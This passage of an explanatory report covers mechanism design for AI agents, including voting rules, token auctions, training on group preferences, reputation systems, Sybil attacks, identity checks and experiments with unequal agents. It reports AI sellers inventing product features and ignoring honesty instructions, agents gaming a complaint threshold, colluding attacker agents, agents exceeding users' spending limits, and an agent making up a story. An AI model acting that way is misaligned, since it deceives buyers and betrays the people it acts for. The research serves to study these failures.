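| Farah | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 14 |

The totals break the cycle, and the city wins. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only rules that use rankings. But Dora's agent can lower its score for the city to 0, which cuts the city's total to 10, so the beach wins. Gibbard proved a broader theorem that also covers scores. It shows that no nontrivial voting procedure that doesn't use chance gives every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

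Payments get around Gibbard's theorem because the theorem allows for any preferences at all, whereas a designer who uses money can assume that everybody wants to pay less. If the scores are dollar values, VCG payments leave Dora worse off if she lies. She would pay 9 dollars for the beach and gain 1 dollar overall, whereas if she is honest she pays 4 dollars and gains 4. The drawbacks are the same as in an auction. Richer users have more influence, and the money has to leave the group, or the friends would again have a reason to distort their scores.

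Sometimes promising a payment is enough to get agents to agree on one outcome. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two companies whose negotiating agents must use the same format. Free-form language is worth 5 to the first company and 3 to the second, a structured format is worth 3 and 5, and a mismatch is worth −2 to each. A mediator promises the first company a bonus worth 6 if it chooses free-form language while the other chooses the structured format. Free-form language is then better for the first company whether the second also chooses it (5 against −2) or not (4 against 3). The second company therefore chooses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. The result is efficient but always favours the first company.

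If both companies follow the same coin toss instead, each gets 4 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because that would cause a mismatch. If each tossed its own coin, they would often end up with different formats.

Lotteries can also remove the incentive to lie. If the three friends draw lots and the winner picks the destination, no agent can gain by misreporting its user's favourite. However, this rule can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If ten people each have a different favourite but all rank the same place second, they will never go there.

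A maximal lottery can choose compromises. It sets the probabilities so that no other option, or lottery over options, would beat it in an average majority comparison. When one option beats every other, that option wins for certain. In the holiday cycle, each destination gets a probability of one third. But this lottery again rewards lying. Dora's average score is 6, but she would get a certain 8 if her agent claimed that she likes the city best, because the city would then beat both alternatives.

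### Adding, multiplying or protecting the worst-off

Even if every agent reported honest scores, the group would still have to choose how to combine them. A social welfare function is a formula that combines everyone's utilities into one score and ranks outcomes by that score. Suppose the agents of a landlord and a tenant must agree on one of three renovation plans. Each person's utility for a plan is how much they would gain from it compared with leaving the building as it is.

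| Plan | Landlord | Tenant | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

Maximising the sum, as utilitarians favour, selects the first plan, because the landlord's large gain outweighs the tenant's loss of 3 or 4 points compared with the other plans. Maximising the minimum selects the third, where the worse-off person does best. Maximising the product, also called Nash welfare, selects the second. The product tends to be higher when results are balanced, but a large enough gain can make up for some inequality.

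The sum and the minimum make sense only if a point means the same for both people. If the tenant's agent uses a finer scale that triples every figure, the tenant's utilities become 3, 12 and 15, although the tenant's preferences have not changed. The third plan now has the highest sum, 20, and the second has the highest minimum, 7. The products all triple, to 36, 84 and 75, so the second plan still has the highest product, just as doubling all of one agent's figures changed nothing under equal budgets.

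The product depends on where each person's scale starts. If the tenant would be homeless without an agreement, every plan might be worth 10 points more to them. The products would then be 132, 98 and 75, and the first plan would win. The tenant's weak position thus leads to a plan that favours the landlord. A person can therefore gain from this rule by making the other side's alternative worse.

Arrow doubted that comparisons between people's utilities had any meaning, so his theorem uses only rankings. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to study what becomes possible with richer information. A designer can impose a common scale, for example by giving each person's favourite plan a score of 1 and giving the option of leaving the building alone a score of 0. The third plan then has the highest total, with about 1.42 points, compared with 1.38 for the second and 1.20 for the first. But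 this scale treats the landlord's gain of 12 and the tenant's gain of 5 as equally important, which is a moral judgement that no measurement can confirm.

None of the three formulas prevents lying. Under the product rule, the tenant's agent could claim that the third plan is worth 6 instead of 5. The plan's product would rise to 30, and the tenant would get their favourite plan.

### Protecting minorities in a shared budget

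When a group makes many decisions, the same majority can win all of them. This is a familiar problem in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out.

Suppose ten households have 1,000 dollars to spend on their building. Six of them vote for a roof terrace (300 dollars), a bicycle shed (300) and a gym (400). The other four vote only for a play area (400). The usual rule funds the three projects with six votes each, and the other four households get nothing they voted for.

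The method of equal shares, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced in 2021, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for:

1. Each household gets 100 dollars.
2. The terrace has six supporters, who pay 50 dollars each.
3. The same six pay another 50 dollars each for the shed, and their money is gone.
4. The gym has no supporter with money left, so the method skips it.
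5. The four remaining households pay 100 dollars each for the play area.

The majority controls 60% of the money and the minority 40%. If some of a project's supporters cannot afford an equal share of its cost, they pay what they have and the others cover the rest. The method treats such a project as less popular and may fund others first.

*An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) defines the protection for a group whose members all vote for the same set of projects. If the group's share of the voters is at least as large as the set's share of the budget, at least one member must have voted for as many of the funded projects as the set contains. The four households are 40% of the voters and the play area costs 40% of the budget, so the rule has to fund a project that at least one of them voted for. When voters give scores instead of approvals, equal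 shares meets a similar guarantee up to one project, according to *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026).

This guarantee benefits a minority only if its members agree on projects. If four households each had a different favourite, they would have only 100 dollars for each project. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) develops guarantees for groups whose members agree less closely.

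The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, in April 2023. Its 6,586 voters chose among 64 environmental projects with a budget of one million zloty, about 220,000 euros. Each voter's equal share was about 151 zloty, but some shares would have gone unspent because the projects those voters chose had too little support. The town therefore raised the virtual share to 313 zloty, and 30 projects won, costing 995,079 zloty in total.

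Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, compare this result with what the usual rule would have produced from the same votes. Under equal shares, 18% of voters got none of the projects they voted for, compared with 28% under the usual rule. Equal shares dropped four expensive projects and funded eleven others, including some in the south of the municipality, which would otherwise have got nothing. The comparison uses real ballots, but people might have voted differently under the usual rule, and the team includes all three inventors of equal shares.

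About half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, and most of the voters who got nothing were among them. The municipality of Świecie adopted the method later that year and therefore required everyone to choose at least three projects, as *Świecie 2023* explains. An AI agent could help by reading all 64 proposals for its user.

An agent could also exploit the method by leaving popular projects off its ballot. An educational path in Wieliczka cost 100,000 zloty, but its supporters had only 93,900 left, partly because many of them had together spent 40,000 on a more popular green-space project. If enough of them had not voted for the green space, the path could have won, and the green space might still have won with money from its other supporters.

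Cities in Poland, Switzerland and the Netherlands used equal shares between 2023 and 2025. In Aarau, Switzerland, it funded 17 of 35 projects, while the usual rule would have funded seven. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reports that every district of Aarau got at least one project, whereas the usual rule would have funded only projects in the centre or for the whole city. However, several small projects can displace a large one with more votes. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a later variant that allows limited overspending for broadly popular projects.

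### Writing one text together

A joint text is harder to divide into projects. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues at Google proposed an early rule for this case in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes a text one piece, or token, at a time by giving each possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. The rule is therefore known as a token auction, but it is unrelated to tokens as a virtual currency. For simplicity, each token here is a word.

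Every agent submits a bid and its model's probabilities for the next word. The auction combines them into a weighted average:

probability of a word = sum of (each agent's bid × its probability for that word) ÷ sum of all bids

*Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025) gives an example in which three agents bid to influence the word that follows "Mechanism Design for". The first bids 1 and wants "Large" with a probability of 80% and "Generative" with 20%. The second bids 2 and wants only "Large", and the third bids 2 and wants only "Generative". The auction weights each agent's preferences by its bid, so "Large" gets a probability of (0.8 + 2 + 0) ÷ 5 = 56%, and "Generative" gets 44%. It then draws a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a demonstration with an airline and a holiday resort, similar bids produced an advertisement for both, but when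 one bid much more, the advertisement left the other out.

The theory assumes little more than that an agent prefers one set of probabilities to another if every word's probability is closer to the agent's target without crossing it. Dütting and colleagues want a rule to have two properties. An agent should pay more if and only if it gets a better result, and its rivals' bids should not reverse which of its own bids serves it better. They prove that any rule with both properties is equivalent to one in which a higher bid never gives the bidder a worse result.

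The weighted average passes this test, but a similar rule that averages the logarithms of the probabilities fails it. Suppose two agents both want one word to have a probability of 50% but disagree about two other words. One agent wants those words at 40% and 10%, and the other wants them at 10% and 40%. With equal bids, the logarithmic rule gives the word they agree on a probability of about 56%. An agent that raises its bid from almost nothing to match its rival's therefore moves that probability away from the 50% they both want.

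Rules that pass the test also allow a version of second-price payments. Without the first agent's bid, "Large" and "Generative" would each have a probability of 50%. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Large" if the number is below that word's probability. The first agent's bid changes the word only if the number falls between 0.50 and 0.56. If the number is 0.53, a bid of about 0.44 would have been enough to change the word, so the agent pays 0.44. If its bid does not change the word, it pays nothing.

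This result covers bids for one word at a time and assumes that agents report their probabilities honestly. Duetting and Zuo consider this assumption realistic because language models encode preferences in a way that is hard to manipulate. But in their example, the first agent could claim to want "Large" with certainty. This would raise the word's probability to 60%, closer to the 80% the agent really wants, although the agent would also pay more on average. A company could produce such a lie just by instructing its model to insist on certain words.

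*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that bidding on every word requires too much communication, and suggests bidding on the finished text instead. Later work has moved in that direction. In a 2024 design by Soumalias and colleagues, a model generates several complete texts, and the payments give bidders a reason to report their true preferences among them.

Duetting and Zuo also suggest using the auction when several stakeholders of a company write a report together. If departments bid money, the richest one would have the most influence over the conclusions. Their proposal also allows payments in something other than money, so the departments could bid from equal virtual budgets.

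### Combining judgements to train one model

Developers of AI models face a similar problem when they train one model on the judgements of many people. They usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to score answers accordingly, and then adjust the first model to produce answers that score highly. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues argued that this method already combines conflicting preferences, but by a rule that is not made explicit. They urged developers to use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what form the feedback should take, and how to combine it.

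*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research showing that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scoring model, the usual method ranks answers as the Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them.

It also shares the Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies. C wins in the 23-voter example, but if we add a copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original, B wins by 47 points to C's 35, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. This can easily happen in training, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Agents that propose options for a group vote could also add near-copies on purpose. Procaccia and colleagues have shown how to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone has to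 define what counts as similar.

Real scoring models are less flexible than the Borda result assumes, so they can fail in a more basic way. Ge and colleagues proved that some simple scoring models can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. This violates Arrow's third condition, which all standard voting rules satisfy.

Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, trains a model to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against any rival, without using the scores. For a fixed question with a limited set of answers, this amounts to a maximal lottery, so the model varies its answers when majority preferences form a cycle.

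The choice between a sum and a product also affects what developers need to ask people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two answers have the same sum, but the first has the higher product. One comparison per person cannot determine which answer has the higher product, because it shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to optimise any social welfare function the developers choose.

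## What can reputation add, and whom does it shut out?

Auctions and votes determine who gets something, but people may not keep to the deal. The clinic's agent might win a slot and never pay, or the student's agent might sell a slot and then use it anyway. Reputation, a record of how an agent has behaved, discourages this because a cheat loses later business. An operator can also give priority to agents with good records. This gives agents more reason to behave well, but it also puts new agents at a greater disadvantage because they start with no record.

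### When does honesty pay?

Suppose the student holds a slot every night and sells it to the clinic for 40 dollars, paid in advance. The slot is worth 20 dollars to the student, so the student gains 20 dollars from each honest sale. If the student's agent takes the money and keeps the slot, the student gains 40 dollars that night, 20 more than from an honest sale. But if the clinic then never buys again, the student misses out on 20 dollars every later night.

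The weight of those later nights depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a dollar from the next deal is worth today. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the dealings may end. Honesty pays if

one-time gain from cheating ≤ gain per honest deal × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The fraction is the sum δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, with one term for each later deal. In the example both gains are 20 dollars, so honesty pays if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the later sales are worth 180 dollars today, far more than the 20 dollars gained by cheating. If δ is 0.2, they are worth only 5 dollars, so cheating pays more.

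A family that books one holiday a year may never deal with the same hotel twice, so the hotel's own records give the family's agent little reason to behave well. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explain that a shared record lets future dealings influence behaviour even when they will be with other people. A shared record doesn't help if an agent knows that a deal is its last.

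### From ratings to a score

The simplest reputation score is the share of an agent's ratings that are good. It ranks an agent whose only rating is good (100%) above an agent with 98 good ratings out of 100 (98%). The beta rule, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, corrects this by adding one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one to each agent's record. The first agent then scores 2/3, or 67%, and the second 99/102, or 97%. An agent with no ratings scores 50%.

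Both scores count every rater equally, so an agent can improve its own by inventing raters. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give more weight to raters who themselves have high scores. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where people rated whether a download was genuine:

1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with another agent from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
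2. It divides each result by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Otherwise an agent could gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. An agent's score is the sum, over all raters, of the rater's own score × the share of trust that the rater gives it.
4. Because each score depends on the others, a computer starts with equal scores and repeats step 3 until they stop changing.

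| Trust given by | To the firm | To the clinic | To the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Clinic | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Student | 0 | 1 | – |
| **Final score** | **0.24** | **0.47** | **0.29** |

The clinic's score, for example, is 0.24 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 1 = 0.47.

Now add two fake agents that rate only each other. If all five agents start with 0.20, the fakes pass their scores back and forth and keep 0.20 each, which puts them above the student (0.18) and the firm (0.14). Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by choosing a few agents to trust from the outset, such as the network's founders:

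new score = (1 − a) × score from step 3 + a × starting trust

If the clinic is the only agent with starting trust and a is 0.2, the fakes lose a fifth of their score in every round and end with nothing. The clinic gets 0.53, the student 0.26 and the firm 0.21. In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants colluded. The method depends on which agents start with trust, because a colluder among them would undermine the scores.

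### What was a good record worth on eBay?

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured the value of a seller's record by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a dealer in old postcards and one of the researchers, had an eBay account with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, picked at random, from the old account and the other from a new one. Packaging, delivery and replies to questions were the same for both.

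The old account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay the old account 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers rather than the public score. Buyers who had previously rated the old account made up 24% of its bidders, counted lot by lot, but 11% of the new accounts' bidders.

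A premium this size only weakly deters fraud. A seller who keeps the payment for a 15-dollar lot and starts again under a new name loses about $1.23 on each later sale, so the fraud is profitable unless the seller expects to make at least 13 more sales.

The new accounts collected only positive ratings over the 12 weeks, up to 17 each, but these had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Neither did bad ratings. The researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more pairs of lots. Accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots, and those without sold 16. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers saw only the overall score and never opened the details. In another study, the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it beside the score in 2003. AI agents could read every comment before buying, so bad ratings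 might affect their decisions more.

### Does a bad record make AI sellers honest?

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a reputation penalty would stop AI sellers from inventing product features. The study simulated markets of 30 sellers each, using real catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each seller's agent saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, then wrote a listing. The agents ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older models by the time of the study.

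Telling the agents to be honest did not work. When they were under pressure to win sales, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Even the most sceptical of four AI buyers chose a listing with one invented feature over an honest listing 80% of the time.

The platform in the simulation could not check the features. It saw only complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that ignores a normal level of complaints:

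loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6 × current reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

There is no penalty below 7.5%. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and the platform chooses c to set the overall severity of the penalty. A top-rated seller loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation for the same complaints. The researchers assume that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each lie by a trusted seller produces fewer complaints.

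Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint and 96% under the beta rule. Buyers also fared better because sellers with low reputations sold less.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied. They became more honest only when the researchers added a short note to their instructions after each fall in reputation. The note told an agent to reconsider whatever might have reduced its sales, without mentioning honesty. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, the rate at which agents invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A neutral note at the same points had no effect. Explaining in every round how lies, reputation and sales were linked worked much less well, and about half of the features the agents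 added were still false.

The formula for when honesty benefits an agent assumes that the agent notices why it lost business, but these agents mostly did not. A platform can impose the penalty itself, but it can add a note to the agents' instructions only if the sellers cooperate. A more calculating agent could also avoid the penalty by keeping its lies below the threshold. Yang and colleagues found that the harm such an agent could do without penalty rose more than fivefold when mistaken complaints became four times as common. Language models told to stay below the threshold lied too much and lost their reputations.

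### Why new names are a problem

A penalty does little to deter an agent that can discard its name. Friedman and Resnick study this problem in a game where players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can cooperate if names are permanent, because other players punish a cheater in the next round. But a cheater who can easily take a new name can return as a newcomer and avoid that punishment.

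Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that they cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. This makes starting again under a new identity unattractive. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the paper's formulas imply that established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 on average in the first round, while an established player earns 1.06. The average across all players is 0.95, compared with 1 if everybody cooperated, so the total loss is small but newcomers bear it.

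Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would rarely spare them suspicion in a large population, because somebody cheats or makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that under these conditions no stable arrangement does substantially better than dues.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would have to deter rich players from cheating and re-entering without excluding poor ones. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to rich ones. If players stay for ten rounds on average, taking part is worth about 10 points to each player. A fee high enough to deter the rich would cost a poor player over 100 points.

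### Many names at once

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many names at once, as false-name bidders do in auctions. EigenTrust gave no score to fakes that nobody else trusted, but an agent with some real trust can pass it to a fake. Suppose the student gives all its trust to one fake, which gives all its trust back. If the clinic is still the only agent that the operator trusts from the outset, the student's score rises from 0.26 to 0.35 and the clinic's falls from 0.53 to 0.26, which puts the student above the clinic.

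Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that part of this problem is unavoidable. As the computer scientist Traupman explains, their theorem covers symmetric reputation systems, in which scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and stay the same if the agents swap names. An attacker can copy the entire network, creating a fake agent for each real one and the same ratings among the fakes. A symmetric system gives each fake the same score as its original, so the attacker controls an agent that scores as high as the best-rated real one.

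A system can avoid the theorem's limit by treating some agents differently, as EigenTrust does with its starting trust. Feldman and colleagues instead use maximum flow, which scores an agent by how much trust can reach it through the network when each link has a limit. If the clinic trusts the student at 3 and the student trusts ten fakes at 100 each, no more than 3 can flow from the clinic to any fake. The fakes therefore cannot outrank the student in the clinic's ranking, though all ten could score 3 and each ask for a slot. An honest newcomer with no link to the clinic scores zero.

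Attackers can also earn trust by doing good work in one field and then exploit it in another. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* with 100 agents and five kinds of work. The attackers wrote good code and praised one another, then did bad work on security reviews.

| How agents chose whom to hire | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
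| At random | 21.8% |
| One EigenTrust score for all work | 37.6% |
| A separate EigenTrust score for each kind of work | 21.6% |
| Linked scores, with deposits that cheats forfeit | 2.9% |

A single score was worse than none, because it directed people to the attackers. The deposits made the largest difference in the new method. Without them, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time. The simulation assumed the network could obtain proof of bad work, which may be harder in practice. The method also had a false-positive rate of 55%, so it would wrongly flag many honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say the method needs better thresholds and a way to appeal before anyone uses it.

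### Proving who is behind an agent

Identity checks make it harder to discard a name or invent new ones. Different checks establish different things, and most require people to give up some privacy.

| Check | What it can prove | Privacy cost | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The same digital key controls the agent as before | Others can link its dealings | Few people, but a cheat can get a new one |
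| Verifiable credential | An issuer vouches for a fact, such as 50 completed sales | The holder reveals part of its history | Agents without a recognised issuer |
| Link between user and code | A registered user is responsible for a known version of the agent | Someone must check the user's identity | People without accepted documents |
| Vouching by other people | Verified people consider the user a unique person | It reveals who knows whom | People with few verified contacts |
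| Iris scan | The same eye has not registered before | The user must trust the scanner with a body measurement | People who cannot reach a scanner or refuse to use it |
| Meeting in person | Each person who attended got one name | Others see who attends | People who cannot travel or attend |

A marketplace issues a credential by signing a statement about a seller's record. The seller's agent stores the credential, and a buyer's agent checks the signature. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building reputations from many such statements by different issuers. The signature shows that nobody has altered the statement, but the buyer still has to trust the issuer, because a dishonest seller could set up its own marketplace and sign praise for itself.

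A company can replace the model behind an AI agent but keep the agent's name, so the agent's record may not reflect how it behaves now. Zhang and colleagues therefore link each identifier to a digital fingerprint of the agent's program and settings, and to a responsible user. Every update adds an entry to a chain, so others can see that the agent has changed. In their prototype, producing a proof took 39 to 48 seconds for small records and about three minutes for larger ones, while checking it took less than a tenth of a second. They would save the most demanding proofs for disputes.

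Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a unique human being, but it doesn't show that the person is honest or stop them from lending the account to someone else. Tomašev and colleagues describe Worldcoin, a project that turns an iris scan into a unique code and is designed not to store or reveal the scan. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online name without giving up anonymity.

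Friedman and Resnick suggest using cryptography to limit each person to one pseudonym without revealing whose it is. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A person puts a chosen pseudonym inside, seals the envelope and signs the outside with their real name. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope. The carbon copies the signature onto the paper inside, so the person gets a signed pseudonym that the issuer has never seen. The issuer could still guess whose it is if the person uses it immediately, so it is safer to wait. In their model, giving each person one permanent pseudonym restores full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first.

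### How newcomers fall further behind

Swanson's new accounts offered the same goods and service as his old one but earned less. The gap can widen when reputation also determines who gets served. Suppose the cluster's operator gives its two slots each night to the agents with the most nights of good use on record. The firm and the clinic have ten each, and the student has none. After a month they have 40 each and the student still has none, because only an agent with a slot can show that it uses slots well.

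A long record also protects an agent that starts to cheat. Under the beta rule, an agent with 100 good deals followed by five frauds scores 94%, while a newcomer with five good deals and no frauds scores 86%. Giving recent ratings more weight would reduce this protection, but it would also let a cheat recover its score sooner. EigenTrust can be harsher on newcomers, because step 1 gives zero both to agents that have cheated the rater and to agents the rater has never met.

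Ratings may be unfair even to agents with long records. Sellers on eBay received negative ratings only 1% of the time, and Friedman and Resnick report that users apparently held back for fear of a bad rating in return. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may also learn prejudices, such as favouring members of their own group or treating people differently because of irrelevant characteristics.

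The penalty that spared honest sellers in Yang and colleagues' simulation might not spare those who face prejudice. Suppose buyers wrongly complain about 5% of an honest seller's products, but roughly 12.5% if the seller has a foreign name. The seller with the foreign name is then 5 percentage points over the threshold and loses reputation without having lied. The platform sees only complaints, so it cannot tell this seller from a liar. It could pay for test purchases and check the products itself.

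Operators can help newcomers in several ways, but each has a drawback. One is to reserve some capacity for them. Giving the student the clinic's slot one night in ten would lose 40 dollars of value on that night, an average of 4 dollars a night, but it would let the student build a record. The reserved slots would also attract established users posing as newcomers, so the operator would need to limit each person to one name.

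A service could also let newcomers bring a record from elsewhere. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, honest newcomers started with a score of 0.0146 when verified evidence from other kinds of work counted, compared with 0.0019 when it did not. People who are new to every service have no record to bring. Counting outside records also gives attackers a reason to build up trust in easy work first, so the method gives less weight to records from unrelated fields.

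A deposit can take the place of a record. Zhang and colleagues would require a deposit large enough that the part a cheating agent forfeits covers the most it could gain from a single attack. If the student's agent could gain 20 dollars by cheating and would forfeit half of its deposit, the deposit would have to be at least 40 dollars. Honest users get a deposit back, which they wouldn't with an entry fee, but they need to have the money to begin with. They could also lose money if the system wrongly flags them for cheating. An operator could lend poorer users the deposit, but it would bear the loss if they cheated.

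Permanent pseudonyms would let a service trust newcomers immediately, since nobody could return as a newcomer under a different name. In Friedman and Resnick's model, this works because players cheat anyone who uses an ordinary name. A person who cannot get a permanent pseudonym, or does not trust the company or government that issues it, would then be worse off than a newcomer under a system of dues, where the poor treatment is temporary.

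## Who gains when some people have better agents?

Two principals can follow the same rules and have equally good records, yet one may do worse because its agent is weaker. Agents differ in how well they bargain, how fast they respond and how much they know about the people they act for. Most of the evidence comes from markets where agents haggle freely, and these differences can affect results more there than in a formal auction.

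### Strong and weak agents in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each with a $100 budget, let Claude models buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

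Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants completed a survey before learning how the markets differed and which one was real. The real market was one of the two with only Opus agents. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

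| What Anthropic measured | Opus compared with Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

The price differences are large for goods with a median price of 12 dollars. They also add up, so the same item would cost about 5 dollars more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than the other way around. In one case, the same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

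People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where the two ends of the scale stood for deals that wronged one side or the other. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out near the middle, but satisfaction ratings showed no clear difference either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) suggests that people didn't notice because they could see the deal they got but not the one a better agent might have got them.

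In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers received about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the difference was only about 1 dollar, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that the way people prompt their agents does affect the results.

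The participants were volunteers from one company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues and using their employer's money. Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive, so businesses that try to exploit weak agents might gain more than the Opus users did. The agents also chose their own trading partners, so if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates include some of that advantage and overstate its skill at haggling.

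### When a weak agent meets a strong one

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. They paired nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen family as buyers and sellers. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from well below the wholesale cost to well above the retail price.

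The researchers used deals between two DeepSeek-R1 agents as the baseline. When a weaker model replaced the buyer, it paid 1% to 2% more. When a weaker model replaced the seller, it received 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 received 14% less. These percentages refer to the selling price, so the seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage. A shop that buys an item for $80 and sells it for $94 makes $14. If the selling price falls by 9.5%, to about $85, the shop makes only about $5.

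The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller, but by 14.9 points between sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. In this market, a shop would gain more from a better agent than its customers would. This may be partly because only sellers knew both the retail price and the cost.

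Some weak agents also broke their users' spending limits. Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices above its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the DeepSeek models and newer GPT models did so in 3% or less. These breaches were most serious when budgets were low, so they would hurt poorer users most. Users with large budgets risked overpaying. Many agents revealed the budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. Agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first affordable price. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. Ordinary payment software could block purchases above the budget, and users could give their agents a limit below the most they would pay.

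### An advantage for whoever answers first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated market that Microsoft built. Customers' assistants looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors, asked competing businesses' agents about matters such as free parking, received proposals and paid. The best models came close to the highest possible total gain when the search tool gave them ideal results, but they did much worse as the market grew.

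Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Unlike a stock exchange, where the rules serve the first order first, this market allowed an assistant to wait and compare proposals, but it often did not. A restaurant with a slow agent could lose a customer who would have preferred its food, and both would be worse off. The businesses and customers were invented, so the figure describes how the models behaved and is weak evidence of how much speed matters in an actual market.

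### What agents do not know about their principals

A fast and skilful agent can still buy the wrong thing. One Project Deal participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home.

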